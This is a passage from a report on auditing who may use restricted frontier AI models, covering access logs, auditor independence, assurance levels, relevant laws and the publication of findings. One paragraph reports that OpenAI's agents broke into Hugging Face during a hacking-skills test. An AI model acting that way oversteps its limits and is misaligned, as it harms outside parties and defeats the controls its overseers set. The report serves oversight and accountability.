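| A customer gives its marketing department Blue access | 60 days | Little more than the public gets | 100 | Medium |
| A removed customer's Red API key keeps working | 60 days | Nearly all advanced requests | Unknown | High |
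| A faulty update opens Red to every paying account | 2 hours | Nearly all advanced requests | Possibly millions | High |

Multiplying the three measures into one score would be misleading. One person with access for 100 days and 100 people with access for one day both come to 100 person-days. The single user is worse if that person is a patient attacker, but the group is worse if the main concern is that someone among many users will misuse the model. The auditor should report each measure alongside the grade. Capability should carry the most weight, because a skilled attacker may need only an hour with Daybreak Red.

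The auditor should also consider whether small exceptions add up. GAO's investigators showed that someone could combine two smaller purchases of radioactive material into a more dangerous quantity. Ten Blue accounts let someone send ten times as many questions, which would help with distillation, but they don't add up to Red access because each account still has Blue's safeguards.

Auditors should record actual use in a separate entry. If the former engineer sent one harmless request, the grade may stay low, but the claim that only eligible people used the model is false.

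Finally, the auditor should group exceptions by cause. Forty accounts left open because customers update their staff lists only once a month may need a single fix, while unrelated exceptions may each need their own. The auditor should then check the rest of the launch for the same causes, because a fault found in a sample has probably affected people outside the sample.

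## Who audits, what they may see and what they report

A developer's own staff could run nearly all of these tests, but outsiders would then have to trust the company that sold the access. The developer could instead hire an outside firm, host independent evaluators in its offices or open its records to a government body.

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit team | Weak, since the developer employs it | Potentially everything, all year | Knows the developer's systems |
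| Hired outside auditor | Moderate, since the developer usually chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | Strong on records and controls; may know less about AI services |
| Embedded evaluator | Moderate, for the same reason | Broad, but the developer may supervise it | Strong on how models behave; less used to customer records |
| Government body | Strong, unless officials chose the customers | Depends on the law or the developer's consent | Can be strong on sanctions and hidden owners; varies on AI |

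Internal auditors can check every week for accounts still open to people who have left, and can examine a faulty update the day after it goes live. They will find it easier to report bad news if they answer to a committee of the board rather than to the head of trusted access who approved the customers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Seven scored 0% on the involvement of internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so some of the seven may have had internal auditors.

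An outside auditor has a reputation to protect, but it may also want more business from the developer or be one of its customers. OpenAI's partners for its restricted models include KPMG and Accenture, so KPMG would have to check its own access if it audited that programme. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, which belongs to Accenture. Faculty would have the same conflict if it checked eligibility at any developer that had admitted Accenture.

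*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also calls for standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. If the auditor's own firm has access to the restricted model, an eligibility audit also needs a different firm to test that account.

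An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a long period and may hear about a debugging route that isn't on any diagram. But according to Reuters, the measures under discussion in October 2026 included having the developers' employees observe embedded teams. An engineer is less likely to mention such a route when a colleague is listening.

Staff may also worry about their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Whoever is right, a developer should tell its staff in writing what they may discuss with an auditor.

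A government auditor doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and it may hold intelligence about hidden owners. But if the Commerce Department audited access under Annex A, it would be checking its own decisions, because Lutnick chose the organisations on that list. GAO, which works for Congress, would be better placed to review his choices.

An outside firm with experience testing access controls is probably the best choice for a first audit. It can use the internal team's weekly checks as evidence if it repeats some of them itself.

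### What an accountant's report covers

In accounting, an attestation is an independent practitioner's signed report on someone else's claim. This differs from an applicant's attestation and from remote attestation of software.

The report can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and gives a positive opinion, such as "the controls operated effectively in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and gives a weaker conclusion, such as "nothing came to our attention that suggests the controls failed". In the invented launch, an auditor who had interviewed the vetting manager could honestly write that nothing came to their attention, without opening the file of the one ineligible organisation.

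A SOC 2 report gives reasonable assurance, but its scope doesn't normally include eligibility. Under its security criteria, the auditor tests whether a company authorises users before giving them credentials and removes access they no longer need. A user is authorised if the company approved them through its own process. If a reviewer overlooks an applicant's excluded owner and signs the approval, the applicant is authorised, and the control can pass.

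Two common exclusions narrow the report further. The auditor can list controls that customers are responsible for, such as reporting staff who leave, without testing them. The developer can also leave a cloud company's controls out of the report. In the invented launch, the report would then not cover the staff lists of all 200 customers or the 20 million requests that come through the cloud platform.

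A developer can ask for a wider report by adding the eligibility rule to the criteria. Or it can commission an "agreed-upon procedures" report, in which the auditor runs a fixed list of tests and reports the results without giving an opinion. This format suits eligibility because many of the results are counts, such as the number of accounts still in use after their holders left. But the developer helps choose the tests, so readers should check that the list includes contractor systems.

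### Assurance levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's safety and security.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of the model, company statements, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
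| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Completely new ways of cheating |

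In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought the top two levels might be possible during 2027 with enough investment. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to fund the audit.

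An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. The auditor can read the eligibility rule and try a dummy account, but can't find a customer with a hidden owner. An AAL-2 auditor might conclude that a company followed its release procedure for a particular launch, which is close to the conclusion an eligibility auditor wants to reach. But the AAL-2 auditor assumes that the sampled areas represent the rest, and a sample will usually miss a handful of ineligible users.

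An eligibility audit therefore needs something like AAL-3 access, but only on one subject. The auditor needs every access record, regular matching against staff lists and the right to follow any route to the model. The work should cost much less than a full AAL-3 audit because it doesn't require the training data or the model's weights. Even at $1 million, an audit of the hypothetical launch would cost $5,000 for each of the 200 customers.

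### Can an auditor accept less access?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether auditors can make up for limited access to a model with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, the number of queries it could use and how much of a model's internal workings it had access to.

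The results depended on the task. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that reported the model's response to a different input. The first step of access to the internals was crucial for detecting lies by large language models, while more queries and computing power helped modestly. Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies have some room to bargain. For example, a company that won't open up its model could offer more queries.

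None of the three tasks was about who had used a model, and Goyal and colleagues mention logs and documents only as possible additions to their method. An eligibility auditor has much less room to negotiate over which kinds of access to accept. A million extra queries would show how the servers treat the auditor's own account, but not who was using key 204 at the water utility. The auditor might accept payroll dates instead of a staff directory, since both show when people left, but there is no good substitute for the access log.

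Even invited investigators can struggle to get full records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety non-profits, planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. According to Reuters, it took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved.

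The researchers learned only by checking the data that two days would not have been enough in that case. A contract for an eligibility audit should let the auditor extend the work if records are missing. It should also let the auditor add questions, because questions written in advance will miss any access route that has been forgotten.

### What developers have to do

Lawmakers have mostly regulated safety frameworks. A law of this kind covers eligibility only indirectly, if the developer's framework promises to vet customers.

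| Measure | What it requires | Does it reach eligibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Indirectly, if the developer's safety commitments include vetting |
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework and follow it | Indirectly, in the same way |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | State-approved private bodies can certify developers | Not specifically |
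| California AB 1405, 2025 version | AI auditors enrol with a state agency | No; it regulates auditors |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories give the EU's AI Office a framework | Partly; vetted API access is one possible safety measure |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | Not expressly |

The wording of a framework can therefore determine whether an eligibility failure breaks the law. Under SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could more easily enforce a commitment that "only verified customers will receive model M" than a promise to restrict access "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used discretionary language for important decisions,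 and the threat of a fine gives them another reason to keep it.

Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance.

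Those auditors could do their job in full without opening a customer file. The controls requested in the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) cover models' capabilities and alignment, and models that might hack other systems. A company could reasonably treat customer vetting as one of its cybersecurity controls, but the quoted text doesn't require this. The company should decide whether the audit will include customer vetting before it hires the auditor, and put the decision in the contract, because readers who hear about an external audit may assume that the auditor also checked who got the model.

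The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would legally require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they had followed their own frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee. The bill lists what a framework must cover, including protection of the model's weights against theft, but the list doesn't include customer vetting.

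Developers would also have to report "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorised access to a model's weights. The group that got into Mythos Preview reportedly used the model, but no report suggests that it obtained the weights, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report the incident under this part of the definition.

The bill has moved slowly. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Politico reported that by 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. If the bill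 hasn't passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

### Ineligible auditors and unpublished rules

A rule that restricts who may use a model can also keep out the people who check it. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, until US officials had tested them. Mint repeated the report and added that Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, because the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". AISI still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

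Exclusion is a bigger problem for AISI, which tests models by using them, than it would be for an eligibility auditor, who mostly needs records. A British auditor could match the Mythos 5.1 log to staff lists without sending the model a request. Tests with dummy accounts are riskier because they would reach the model if the entitlement check failed. The developer can avoid this by putting a simple program behind the check in place of the model. If the program replies to the dummy account, the auditor knows the check has failed without having used the model.

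Some records may also be off limits to foreign auditors. If the US government treats a model's answers as exports, showing stored outputs to a foreign auditor could count as an export. Files on customers in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier might contain information from US officials that a foreign auditor isn't allowed to see. A US firm could examine those files, and the main auditor would then have to state which conclusions relied on that firm's work.

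The White House framework for reviewing new models is unpublished, so an auditor may not be able to see it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown it only to selected companies and that more than 25 organisations had asked for its publication. A company that has seen the framework could perhaps get permission to show it to an auditor. Otherwise, the auditor should report only on the developer's own rule and say so.

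### Confidential and public reports

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

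Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it didn't seek to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of an eligibility report private. The report may name customers or describe a broken check that attackers could use to get in. Customers may also be more willing to share payroll records if few people will see the results. METR and Redwood also worried that a developer might not invite outsiders after the next serious incident. They acknowledged that this concern affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on Hugging Face, although they stood by their findings.

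One argument for publishing audit reports is that developers make their claims about restricted access in public, partly to reassure people that a dangerous model is in safe hands. A hospital that attackers might target has no contract with the developer and can't ask for a confidential report. Private reports can also give a false picture of the industry. If ten developers commission audits and the three whose audits find ineligible use withhold the reports, the public will see seven clean reports and no failures. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter from evaluators that calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

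Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while publishing a summary or redacted version. Accountants already do something similar. A detailed SOC 2 report goes to customers and others who need it, and a company can publish a shorter version called a SOC 3.

This compromise should work better for eligibility than for tests of a model's abilities. Reuters' sources described how information a developer considers a trade secret can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk. But an eligibility auditor can publish the number of ineligible users, how long they had access and which tier they reached without revealing how the model works. The developer should be able to remove customers' names and delay publishing details of a weakness until it has fixed the problem, but it shouldn't be able to approve the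 conclusion. Before anyone knows the result, the developer should commit to publishing the summary.

### A model conclusion

Here is a public conclusion for the invented launch, assuming that the 90-day stage began on 10 March 2027. The findings are invented too.

> We examined whether the developer enforced its eligibility rule for model M from 10 March to 7 June 2027. We applied version 3 of the rule until 30 April and version 4 from 1 May. We covered the developer's own interface, the cloud platform, and the systems that staff and contractors use, but did not look for stolen copies of the model. We repeated all 201 admission decisions, matched every user account to payroll records, and compared the access log with the billing meter. We found three kinds of exception. One admitted organisation had an excluded owner, and its 100 users sent 250,000 requests. Three people sent 41 requests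 after leaving approved organisations. The meter recorded 50 requests that are missing from the log, and we could not establish who sent them. The claim that only eligible people used model M is therefore false. In our opinion, except for the failures that caused these exceptions, the developer's controls operated effectively in all material respects. We would probably not have detected an authorised user who lent an account to someone else, or a customer that added invented employees to its payroll. We give no opinion on whether the rule was a good one or on what users did with the model. The developer chose us and paid for this audit. It removed customers' names from this summary but did not change our findings.

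The auditor answers separately whether the claim is true and whether the controls work, because controls can work well in general even when the claim is false. The answer about the claim comes first, since a developer could otherwise quote the praise for its controls and leave out the ineligible organisation. An auditor that finds no exceptions should write "we found no use by an ineligible person on the routes we covered", which doesn't promise that there was none.

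Accountants call an opinion with an "except for" clause a qualified opinion. If the failures were so widespread that the controls as a whole didn't work, the auditor would give an adverse opinion instead. The auditor should set the threshold for an adverse opinion before starting, because otherwise the developer can argue afterwards that 250,000 requests were only 0.5% of the total. For a tier like Daybreak Red, a single ineligible organisation might be enough.

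Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The auditor could add that nobody should rely on this conclusion for any later period or any cloud platform the developer added after 7 June.
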